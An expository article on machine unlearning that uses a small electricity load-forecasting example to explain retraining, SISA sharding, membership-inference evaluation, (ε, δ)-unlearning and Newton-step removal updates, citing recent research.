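# Machine unlearning: the trade-off between complete forgetting and model performance, and why forecast accuracy can mislead

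## What it means to delete data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model after training has finished. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace most of the early work to privacy regulation. An electricity grid operator, for example, needs to know roughly how much power its customers will use tomorrow so that it can schedule generators today. It trains a load forecaster on past demand to predict future demand from weather, calendar and similar inputs. The operator may later need to remove some of the training data because a customer wants their data erased, a meter was faulty for a month, or someone tampered with the readings. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Task-Aware Machine Unlearning and Its Application in Load Forecasting*,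 applied unlearning to load forecasting, to their knowledge the first such work on power systems.

Deleting stored readings is easier than removing their influence from a trained model. In Finland, a subsidiary of the national grid operator runs the central store of electricity-market data. Fingrid Datahub's *Privacy Statement, Datahub Oy* lists hourly meter values among the personal data in that store and provides for metering data to be deleted automatically six years after submission. If someone trained a forecasting model on those readings in year five, it would still use the same parameters in year seven, because deleting records from a database does not change the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

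A small example shows the problem. Suppose demand was 90 megawatts (MW) on five days and 110 MW on five others. The forecaster has a single parameter, θ, which it returns as the forecast for every day. Least-squares training chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors over the ten days, which is their mean, 100 MW. The operator then has to remove two of the 110 MW days. It deletes their rows from its files, but the forecaster still predicts 100 MW, a figure that depends on all ten days. Refitting the model to the remaining eight days gives (5 × 90 + 3 × 110) / 8 = 97.5 MW. The 2.5 MW difference between the two forecasts is the influence of the deleted days.

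Two values can be removed from a mean by subtracting them from the sum and dividing by the new count. Most models don't allow such a simple correction. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why for neural networks in *Machine Unlearning*. Training makes many small updates to the parameters, each computed on a random batch of samples and starting from the result of the previous update. A sample in an early batch therefore affects every later update, including those computed on other samples. By the end of training, its effect is spread across all the parameters, and no efficient calculation can isolate it.

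### The forget set and the retrained model

These terms are fairly standard, though some papers use different names. The forget set contains the training samples whose influence the operator wants to remove, and the remaining set is the rest of the training data. The test set contains samples kept out of training, which the operator uses to judge how good the forecasts are. The original model is trained on all the training data (100 MW in the example), and the retrained model is trained from scratch on the remaining set alone (97.5 MW).

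With time series, deciding what belongs in the forget set takes some care because training examples overlap. A forecaster that reads recent demand as an input learns from windows, each made of a stretch of history and the stretch of future the model should predict from it. The same reading is a target in some windows and part of the history in others. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting*, put a window in the forget set if any part of it overlaps the deleted interval. For a model that reads a week of hourly data and predicts the next day, deleting one hour therefore puts 168 + 24 = 192 windows in the forget set.

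A request to "delete March" from a trained model is incomplete until someone specifies how strictly to interpret it. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) sets out four increasingly strict readings for stock-market volatility forecasters when a data licence has expired. The first bars the deleted period only from the forecast targets. The second also bars it from the inputs and the statistics that scale them. The third also excludes features computed from the period, such as rolling averages, and the fourth extends to model design decisions that the period may have influenced. Moving from the first reading to the second enlarged Ye's forget set by about 25%.

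Once the forget set is fixed, the retrained model is the natural standard of comparison, since data that never entered training cannot have influenced the result. As Triantafillou and colleagues put it, the aim is to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set, and a retrained model may predict many of the deleted samples well from what it learned elsewhere. Successful unlearning therefore does not require the model to do badly on the deleted data. In the ten-day example, the retrained forecaster misses the two deleted days by 12.5 MW, compared with 10 MW for the original. A method that drove the forecast down to 60 MW would miss them by far more and would be further from correct deletion.

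Researchers who work on large language models often use "unlearning" more broadly, to mean getting a model to refuse certain questions or stop producing certain text. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a precisely specified forget set with retraining as the baseline, because data can still shape a model's parameters even when the model no longer reveals it. The narrower sense is clearly the right one for a load forecaster, since the operator has a list of records to delete and a forecaster cannot refuse to answer.

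### Exact and approximate unlearning

If retraining is the standard, the obvious course is to retrain. The usual objection is that retraining is expensive, but the expense depends on the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's enormous generative models, and point out that thousands of people might each ask for deletion, though an operator could collect requests and serve many with one run. Forecasters are much smaller. Ye's took between 3 and 18 minutes to retrain on a single graphics processor. An operator with one such model and a few requests a year has little reason to look for an alternative. The expense becomes a serious objection only with many models, frequent requests, or much larger networks.

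The other objection to retraining is that the data may be gone. Retraining needs the whole remaining set, and *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names the need to store the full dataset as the main drawback. Xu and Teng also say that retraining is sometimes infeasible because the original dataset is unavailable. An operator that deletes meter readings after six years cannot rebuild a model that learned from them. Many of the alternatives also need the remaining data, though, which weakens the objection. For example, the main update in Xu and Teng's own method uses every remaining sample.

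Alternatives to retraining are either exact or approximate. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data end with different parameters if they start from different random numbers, so Yoon and colleagues require the models produced by unlearning to have the same probability distribution as those produced by retraining. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions stay within a chosen tolerance. Several distance measures are reasonable, and they can be applied to the parameters or to the model's outputs.

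The best-known exact method is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The letters stand for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and the method works like this:

1. Divide the training data into shards, so that each sample sits in just one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within a shard, feed in the data one slice at a time, and save the parameters before each new slice.
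4. To make a prediction, run all the models and combine their answers. Bourtoule and colleagues classify images and records, and mostly take a majority vote; a load forecaster would take an average.

When a deletion request arrives, only the model whose shard contains the sample needs retraining, starting from the parameters saved before the sample's slice was added. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices per shard, this reduces the computation for one request by a factor of up to $(R+1)S/2$ compared with full retraining.

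The speed-up is smaller in practice, since several requests will usually affect several shards. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, 39 requests gave a speed-up of only 1.36 times, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the true label is among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn the task well. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points.

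SISA's deletion is exact only with respect to its own way of training. If the ten days are split so that one shard has three of the 110 MW days and two of the 90 MW days, and the other shard has the rest, the two shard models predict 102 and 98 MW, and their average is 100, as before. If both deleted days come from the first shard, its model's prediction drops to 96.67 and the average to 97.33. The deletion is exact because sharded training without those two days would have given the same result, but one model fitted to all eight remaining days would predict 97.5. Any accuracy the operator loses by splitting up its data is also lost from the first day of service, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

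SISA also has to be in place before training starts. Bogen and colleagues note that a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, cannot be converted afterwards. The same is true of a load forecaster already in service. Approximate methods, including Xu and Teng's, instead start from the original model and change its parameters directly. Despite the name, a good approximate method produces exactly the same model as retraining would if the model is simple enough, such as a linear forecaster trained on squared error.

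### Private records and bad records

The reason for deleting data affects what counts as success. Xu and Teng distinguish two purposes. In privacy-driven unlearning, a customer asks the operator to remove sensitive data, because household load can reveal identity and behaviour. The goal is a model that looks as if it had never trained on those records, though what the law requires is a separate matter. The records themselves are usually accurate. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that removing such good data typically makes a model worse, as one would expect.

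In security-driven unlearning, the operator wants to remove data because it is malicious, biased or wrong. The aim is to remove the harm and keep whatever is useful. Xu and Teng argue that complete removal can go too far, because faulty records may still carry information. The ten-day example supports this. Suppose the two deleted days came from a meter that read 4 MW too high, so that true demand on those days was 106 MW. With corrected readings, the forecast would be 99.2 MW. The original forecast of 100 MW is off by 0.8 MW because of the fault, but deleting both days gives 97.5 MW, which is off by 1.7 MW. The faulty readings still showed correctly that demand was high, and deletion discards that information along with the error.

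Removal can also fall short if the operator has not found all the bad data. Goel and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by corrupting a small share of the training images, 1% in most tests, and flagging only some of them for deletion. Even when 80% were flagged, retraining without those images did not remove the damage, because the other 20% were still in the training set. It is unclear how far this applies to meter data. A broken meter tends to produce bad readings over a clear range of dates, but an attacker who alters scattered readings leaves no such range. Still, the result makes the retrained model a doubtful standard for removing bad records, even though it is a sound one for private records. Bourtoule and colleagues exclude data poisoning from their aims for a related reason: undoing the damage to accuracy is a weaker requirement than removing every trace of a sample.

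### Two scores for a forecast

To say that deletion makes a forecaster worse one needs a score. The two usual ones for load forecasts are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Write $y_i$ for the actual load in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast, and $N$ for the number of cases. Then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2$$

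$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_i - y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

with MAPE in per cent. MSE punishes large misses heavily, since doubling an error quadruples its contribution. MAPE counts each miss in proportion to the load on the day. Operators commonly train on one and report the other: Xu and Teng fit their forecasters with MSE and note that evaluation usually goes by MAPE. They call both of them statistical criteria, because both look only at the gap between forecast and outcome.

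Suppose the test set contains 90 MW and 110 MW days in equal numbers, like the original ten. The original forecast of 100 MW misses every day by 10 MW, so its MSE is 100. The retrained forecast of 97.5 MW misses the low days by 7.5 MW and the high days by 12.5 MW, so its MSE is 106.25. Deletion has made the forecaster worse by MSE but slightly better by MAPE, which falls from 10.10% to 9.85%. A megawatt of error is a larger percentage of a 90 MW day than of a 110 MW day, so MAPE is biased toward low forecasts.

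Two standard measures of accuracy can give conflicting results even for a forecaster with one parameter, so it is hard to define a single "performance" that unlearning should preserve. Neither measure includes the cost of running the operator's generators based on the forecast, and that cost is the reason for having a forecaster. An operator with records to remove therefore has to decide how much forgetting, if any, to give up for performance, and which measure of performance to protect.

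## How completeness of forgetting is measured

If a deletion is complete, the unlearned model matches the retrained model. Researchers measure that match in several ways, and the same model can pass one test and fail another. Most of these measures need a retrained model for comparison, so they are mainly useful for testing an unlearning method before relying on it. An operator that already had the retrained model could use that instead.

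### Distance between parameters

The most direct measure is the distance between the two models' parameters, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ten-day forecaster has only one parameter, so the distance is the difference in that parameter, which is 2.5 MW between the original model and the retrained one. A correct deletion reduces the distance to zero.

Measuring the distance between the unlearned model's parameters and those of a retrained model works well for a linear forecaster trained on squared error. As long as no input duplicates the others, such a model has only one best set of parameters, and retraining always finds it. The distance also limits how far the forecasts can differ. If the parameters differ by a vector $d$, the forecasts for inputs $x$ differ by $d \cdot x$, whose size is at most the length of $d$ times the length of $x$. At zero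 distance the forecasts are identical for every input, so no other test can distinguish the models. Small nonzero distances are harder to interpret because they depend on units. Switching the temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides its coefficient by 1.8 without changing any forecast.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why parameter distance fails as a measure for neural networks. First, very different parameters can compute the same function. For example, a network might have two hidden units, one with input weight 1 and output weight 3, the other with input weight 2 and output weight 1. Swapping the units leaves the output unchanged, but the two lists of parameters are 3.16 apart. Second, training is random, so a second retrained network would be some distance from the first, even though neither trained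 on the forget set.

Evaluators without a retrained model sometimes score unlearning by how far the model has moved from the original in the direction they expect retraining to take it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, object that this gives a direction but doesn't define when deletion is complete. Under this scoring, cutting the ten-day forecast to 60 MW would score higher than the correct answer of 97.5 MW.

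### Agreement with the retrained model

Cao and Yang originally defined completeness as the percentage of samples in a representative test set on which the unlearned model and a retrained model make the same prediction. Forecasts are rarely identical to the last decimal, so the natural equivalent for a load forecaster is the average gap between the two models' forecasts. If training involves no randomness, exact deletion gives 100% agreement, or a gap of zero. Neural network training usually does involve randomness, so a fairer benchmark for networks is how closely two retrained models agree with each other.

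Completeness depends on whether the unlearned model repeats the retrained model's predictions, right or wrong, so a mistake they share counts as agreement. For this reason, Wang and colleagues call accuracy comparisons misleading as evidence of forgetting. In the ten-day example, on a test set split equally between 90 MW and 110 MW days, a forecast of 102.5 MW has the same MSE as the retrained forecast of 97.5 MW, even though the "deletion" moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

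Agreement is still an average, so it can be high even when the models differ on the cases that matter. If a household's data affects the forecast on only 5 unusual days out of 1,000, a model that kept all of that influence would agree with the retrained model on 99.5% of days.

### Accuracy on the forget set

Many evaluations look at the deleted samples themselves and treat errors on them as a sign of forgetting. The problem is knowing how many errors to expect. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, removed half the images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared several unlearning methods with retraining. They also ran a simple membership attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a sample was in its training data. These are some of their results, in per cent:

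| Model | Errors on forget set | Attack failure rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.07 | 94.76 |
| Retrained | 9.47 | 22.50 | 93.30 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 10.67 | 3.70 | 90.70 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.37 | 0.00 | 85.98 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 66.45 | 5.12 | 88.59 |

The retrained model correctly classified more than 90% of the deleted images because it had learned from the remaining images of the same class. Zero accuracy on the forget set is therefore usually the wrong target. It makes sense when the forget set is an entire class, since a classifier trained without any examples of a class has no basis for predicting it.

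Gradient ascent changes the parameters to increase the error on the forget set, and selective synaptic dampening shrinks the parameters that matter most to that set. Both raised the error on the forget set far above the retrained model's and also reduced accuracy on the test set. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, argue that a model should instead treat the forget set as it treats data it never trained on. Their method moves the outputs on the forget set toward the original model's average output for held-out samples of the same classes.

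An unlearned model can make about as many errors on the forget set as a retrained model while its outputs still reveal which images were in training. Noisy gradient descent, which continues training on the remaining set with random noise added, came within about one percentage point of the retrained model's error rate on the forget set. But the membership attack failed against it only 3.70% of the time, compared with 22.50% for the retrained model.

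### Membership inference

Researchers usually set up a membership test as a game. A tester trains a model, unlearns the forget set, and tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a sample from the forget set or from data the model never trained on. The attacker can query the unlearned model and has to guess which group the sample came from. Against a model retrained without the forget set, the attacker should be right half the time, because neither group was in its training data. This only holds if the two groups are otherwise alike. If every deleted day is in March and every comparison day is in July, an attacker can tell them apart by recognizing the season.

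*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) used a basic attack of the kind common in unlearning papers, which tests for a difference between a model's errors on the forget set and on test samples. It fits one rule to half the samples and applies it to the rest. A single rule can fail because some samples are much harder to predict than others. Suppose the forecaster misses an ordinary deleted day by 1 MW after unlearning, but would have missed it by 2 MW if it had never trained on it. For a deleted holiday, the errors are 15 and 20 MW. Any single cut-off misclassifies at least one of these four cases. Separate cut-offs, such as 1.5 MW for the ordinary day and 17 MW for the holiday, classify all four correctly.

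Hayes and colleagues built an attack of this second type, called U-LiRA, by adapting an existing attack to unlearning (Kurmanji and colleagues had already tried a similar adaptation). It works as follows for each sample:

1. Train many "shadow" models on data that includes the sample, then unlearn it from each.
2. Train many others without the sample.
3. Record how confident each model is in the sample's correct label, and fit one bell curve to each group of results.
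4. Query the model under test and see which curve makes its confidence more likely.

They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 different forget sets per network, with 200 images in each set. That gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half used as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, both the basic attack and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the basic attack fell below 55%, close to guessing, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. The basic attack made the methods look much better than they were because it applied a single rule to all samples.

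Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning for too long can make a sample easier to detect again. They fine-tuned a language model on random strings and then tried to unlearn them by further training on the remaining data. The strings were hardest to detect after two passes through the data. With more passes, the model's errors on them grew unusually large, and by the tenth the attack was as successful as before unlearning. Unlearning can also expose the remaining data. After one popular method, which raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the remaining set, the attack did better on nearly 70% of the remaining images they tested. An operator that honours one household's request this way could make other households' records easier to detect.

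Choosing forget samples at random also makes a method look more effective than it is, because most samples leave little trace. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined samples that models tend to memorize with ordinary ones, unlearned them together and tested whether an attack could still identify the memorized ones as training data. Against a version of gradient ascent, the attack identified at least 20% of them on two image datasets while wrongly flagging only 1% of samples that had never been in training. Guessing at the same error rate would identify 1%. For short sequences of text, the figure reached 54%.

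They also separate two questions that a single membership score combines. To measure privacy, they compare a deleted sample with one that was never in training, using unlearned models for both. To measure how well the method imitates retraining, they compare unlearned models with retrained ones. The results can differ because unlearning may change a model's outputs on all sorts of samples. An attacker might then be unable to tell whose records the operator deleted, even though the model clearly differs from a retrained one. The first comparison matters more for a household's privacy, but only the second tests completeness in the sense used here.

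How much these problems matter depends on what the test is for. In Hayes and colleagues' results, the weaker attack ranked the methods in roughly the same order as U-LiRA. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this to justify measuring relative improvements with low-compute attacks. Using such attacks is reasonable for choosing between methods, but not for telling a customer that their data is gone. There is also a conflict of interest because, as *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, someone evaluating an unlearning method wants the attack to fail, while a real attacker wants it to succeed. Researchers who test their own method therefore have little incentive to look for a stronger attack.

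The stronger attack takes a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues used 128 shadow models with a sample unlearned and 128 without it, though many samples can share the same models. Ye's volatility forecasters took 3 to 18 minutes to retrain, so training 256 of them would take between 13 and 77 hours. That might be worthwhile once, to check a method that an operator plans to use for years, but it makes no sense after each request.

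### (ε, δ)-indistinguishability

A failed attack shows only that one attack failed. To rule out every possible attack, a formal definition compares the full range of models that unlearning and retraining could produce. Write $\theta^r$ for the parameters of a retrained model and $\theta^u$ for those of an unlearned model. Both are random, because training is. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible parameter values,

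$$\Pr[\theta^r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta^u \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\theta^u \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta^r \in R] + \delta$$

The probability of any outcome under one procedure is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and with ε = 3 it is about 20. For retraining itself, ε and δ are both zero.

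Under this definition, an approximate method for a simple forecaster can fail completely over a difference too small to matter to a grid operator. Retraining the ten-day model always gives exactly 97.5 MW. If an approximate method always gives 97.51 MW, then the set containing only 97.5 has probability 1 under retraining and 0 under unlearning, so no finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1. Adding random noise to the parameters can lower ε by making the two distributions of results overlap. But Hsu and colleagues note that as the noise grows, the model depends less on its training data and may perform worse. A method could reach a very low ε by adding so much noise that its forecasts are useless.

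For most methods that people use on neural networks, nobody knows ε from theory, so researchers estimate it from attacks. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, did this for the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some people's photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. An attack tries to tell whether a given model came from unlearning or retraining. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that it mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate is

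$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

An attack that guesses at random has both rates at 50%, so the estimate is zero when δ is zero. Suppose instead that an attack correctly identifies 20% of unlearned models and mislabels 1% of retrained ones as unlearned. It is right only 59.5% of the time overall, but the estimate is log(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. The average success rate doesn't show how strong the evidence is when this attack labels a model as unlearned.

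A weak attack produces a low estimate of ε no matter how much the method has failed to forget. The competition's organizers therefore tried many attacks on each forget sample and kept the highest ε. Some attacks used one threshold on the model's confidence. Others looked for values between two thresholds, because some methods produced more tightly bunched confidences than retraining did, which one threshold can miss. The organizers estimated ε separately for each sample, since two methods with the same overall ε can treat many individual samples very differently. A stronger attack than any they tried could still raise the estimate.

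### Scoring completeness sample by sample

Membership attacks classify a sample as either in the training data or not, but an approximate unlearning method may remove only part of a sample's influence. The revised version of *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each sample a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the model still fits the sample as closely as it did before unlearning, and 0 means that it handles the sample only by generalizing from other data. Completeness is 1 minus the score. A deleted sample that scores above 0 is "under-unlearned", and a remaining sample that scores below 1 is "over-unlearned".

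The method needs only one shadow model that was never trained on the sample. If that model gives a deleted photograph's true label a 60% probability and the original model gives it 99%, the method fills in a series of steps between the two responses, using a scale that stretches differences near 100%. It then measures how far along the series, toward the original model, the unlearned model's response falls. Steps closer to the original model count for more.

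As a check, the researchers removed 500 random samples exactly, by retraining without them, and tested whether the remaining samples scored higher than the deleted ones. In random pairs of one remaining and one deleted sample, the remaining sample scored higher 91% of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, but only 67% of the time on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models were 94% accurate on new images, against 72% for CIFAR-100, so having trained on a particular image made less difference. Likewise, a membership test should detect little in a load forecaster that is about as accurate on new days as on its training days.

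Partial deletion is harder to check because nobody knows the right score. Wang and colleagues took models that had never trained on the original model's data, trained them on it gradually, and saved 20 versions along the way, which they scored from 1/20 to 1. Their measure had a rank correlation with those scores of 0.71 on CIFAR-100 and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, where 1 means a perfect match in order. One leading membership attack had a correlation of −0.36 on CIFAR-10. These results are decent evidence that their measure tracks gradual learning, but a model halfway through learning a sample may not look much like one halfway through unlearning it.

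They then tested seven approximate methods on removing a whole class, running each 100 times. On CIFAR-100, retraining gave the deleted samples an average score of 0.01. Five of the seven left scores between 0.32 and 0.59, well above the 0.1 that they treated as a warning sign. On CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs with ten classes, only two methods did that badly. The CIFAR-100 result is discouraging because removing a class should be one of the easier tasks.

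Remaining samples averaged 0.81 on this scale even in the retrained CIFAR-100 models, so the scores mean little without a retrained model for comparison. The method also measures how far a response rises above the generalizing end of the scale, so a model made deliberately bad at a deleted sample would score near 0 too. This is harmless when the forget set is a whole class, but when it is a few ordinary days of load, overshooting could be mistaken for complete deletion.

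### Near copies and other ways to reach the data

All the measures so far test the deleted samples as they were. Hsu and colleagues ask what happens if someone changes them slightly. Let $x$ be a deleted image with true label $y$, and let $x'$ be a random variation of it within a small distance τ. With $m$ for the unlearned model and $a$ for the retrained one, they define residual knowledge as

$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

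To estimate residual knowledge, researchers test the unlearned model and a retrained model on 100 noisy copies of each image and compare how often each model recognizes them. A ratio of 1 means the two models recognize the copies equally often, and a ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recognizes more of them than retraining would explain. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of deleted images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03, which is too small for a person to notice. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since a second retrained model would also differ from the first on some copies.

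The measure did reveal a problem that standard scores had missed. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, a method based on a linear approximation of the network came close to retraining on the usual accuracy measures, but its ratio stayed above 1. Gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening had the opposite problem on the full dataset, with ratios below 1 even when the images were unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues also argue that such disagreements are inevitable when inputs have many dimensions, even for methods with an (ε, δ) guarantee. Their proof assumes that the unlearned and retrained models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is a strong assumption for two models that are supposed to be nearly the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. As a remedy, they train the model to do worse on altered copies of the forget set. Without a retrained model,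 they can only push the ratio down to 1 or below, and nothing stops it from falling too far.

An evaluator could run a similar test on a load forecaster, which predicts quantities rather than labels, by changing the temperature on a deleted day by half a degree and comparing the unlearned forecaster's errors with those of the retrained one. If both are linear models with identical parameters, their forecasts will also match on altered inputs.

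In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) distinguish "behavioral forgetting", where a large language model appears to have forgotten information on a particular test, from the information being inaccessible by any route a given attacker might use. They call these routes access paths, and they tested one of them, language. Their data consists of invented facts in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the Hindi and Chinese also written in Roman letters. They used English text to remove a tenth of the facts from Meta's Llama 3, then asked the model about them in the other languages.

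An unlearned model passed if a statistical test comparing it with a model trained only on the remaining facts gave a p-value above 0.1. This is a lenient standard, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and a small sample makes passing easier. The unlearned model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the Hindi examples they checked.

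A fixed test can be defended as a practical compromise because testing every route to the information is impossible. Lizzo and Heck accept that such a test supports a narrow claim about that test, but not a claim about privacy. They propose testing in three stages: the original questions, then the same questions in other forms, then deliberate attempts to recover the information. Their experiment covers only one unlearning method in detail, and it uses fictional facts added by fine-tuning, which a model may store differently from personal data from its main training. But one counterexample is enough to support their main point, that passing a fixed test does not guarantee privacy.

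## Removing samples with one second-order update

Training leaves a model at or near the lowest point of its training loss. Deleting samples changes that loss and moves its lowest point, usually not very far. An operator can therefore estimate the new lowest point from the slope and curvature of the changed loss at the original parameters, without retraining. Xu and Teng base their method on this calculation.

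### Deriving the update

Give each training sample $i$ a weight $w_i$, and write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the model's loss on that sample, such as its squared error. The weighted training loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The original model's parameters $\theta^o$ minimize this loss when every weight is 1. Setting the forget set's weights to 0 leaves only the loss on the remaining set, $L_R$, which the retrained parameters $\theta^r$ minimize.

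The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L_R$, lists the slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum, every slope is zero. The Hessian, $H_R$, is a square table of second derivatives showing how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. With a single parameter, the gradient is the slope of a curve and the Hessian is its curvature.

At $\theta^r$ the gradient of the remaining loss is zero. Expanding that gradient to first order around the original parameters gives

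$$0 = \nabla L_R(\theta^r) \approx \nabla L_R(\theta^o) + H_R\,(\theta^r - \theta^o)$$

Solving for the change in the parameters gives the update, with $\theta^u$ for the unlearned model:

$$\theta^u = \theta^o - H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_R(\theta^o)$$

This is one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum.

In the ten-day example, a day with demand $y$ has loss $(\theta - y)^2$, gradient $2(\theta - y)$ and Hessian 2. At the original forecast of 100 MW, each 90 MW day has a gradient of 20 and each 110 MW day has a gradient of −20. Five 90 MW days and three 110 MW days remain, so the gradients sum to 100 − 60 = 40 and the Hessians to 8 × 2 = 16. The step of −40/16 = −2.5 takes the forecast to 97.5 MW, exactly the retrained value.

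The update is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its gradient is linear and a first-order expansion of the gradient has no error. The same holds for any linear forecaster trained on squared error, however many inputs it has, if the Hessian is invertible. Xu and Teng tested this on a linear load forecaster and found that the updated parameters matched the retrained ones at every deletion rate they tried.

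The operator can also compute the update from the forget set. At the original parameters, the gradients of all ten days sum to zero, so the forget set's gradient is −40, the negative of the remaining set's 40. The update is then $\theta^o + H_R^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta^o)$, where $L_F$ is the loss on the forget set. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, point out that the plus sign can seem surprising, and that the update still differs from plain gradient ascent on the forget set. Gradient ascent leaves out the inverse Hessian, which sets the length of the step and, with several parameters, its direction too. If the operator kept taking gradient ascent steps, the forecast would keep falling past 97.5.

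This second form can let an operator update a linear forecaster without the remaining data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, suggest computing the Hessian during training to save time later. With squared error, the Hessian doesn't depend on the parameters. An operator that saved the full-data Hessian before losing the data could therefore subtract the forget set's part (20 − 4 = 16) and calculate the exact update from the deleted records alone.

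### Keeping the full-data Hessian

A version of the update that takes less computation uses the Hessian of all the training data, which is 20 in the example. The step is then −40/20 = −2, and the forecast becomes 98 MW. The step is half a megawatt too small because this Hessian still includes the curvature from the two deleted days.

This version comes from the influence function, which measures how fast the parameters change as one sample's weight changes:

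$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_j} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j(\theta^o)$$

Here $H$ is the full-data Hessian. A 110 MW day has an influence of 20/20 = 1 MW per unit of weight, so reducing its weight from 1 to 0 should lower the forecast by 1 MW. Multiplying the influence by the slope of the test loss estimates the effect on test performance, and performance-aware unlearning uses this estimate to choose weights.

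The method is convenient because one inverse Hessian can be reused for every request, and the estimated effect of deleting a group is the sum of the individual estimates. The true effects are not additive. For example, deleting one 110 MW day lowers the mean by 1.11 MW, and deleting a second lowers it by another 1.39 MW.

Wu, Hashemi and Srinivasa (2022), in *PUMA*, the predecessor of Xu and Teng's method, keep the full-data Hessian for two reasons. They intend the changes in sample weights to be small, and they expect the usual iterative estimates of a Hessian calculation to add more noise than the substitution does. The first reason doesn't quite hold for the forget set, because deletion changes the weight of each sample in it by a full unit. The substitution is still harmless if the forget set is a tiny share of the data. *When unlearning is free* (2025) gives conditions under which the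 error grows with the square of the deleted share, while the effect of deletion grows in proportion to that share. In the ten-day example, deleting 20% of the days makes the update 20% too small. Deleting 1% of a large dataset would make it about 1% too small. Xu and Teng delete up to 30% of their training data, so they have good reason to use the remaining set's Hessian in the deletion step.

The choice also matters when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) but not quadratic, as in logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, studied both versions for logistic regression on bell-curve inputs. They assumed that the number of inputs $d$ and the number of deleted samples $k$ were both much smaller than the square root of the number of training samples. If $d$ is also much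 larger than $k$ and the forget set is random, the influence function's error is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton step's, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs and one deleted sample, it is roughly ten times as large. They say the influence function captures the qualitative pattern of a change well but tends to underestimate its size.

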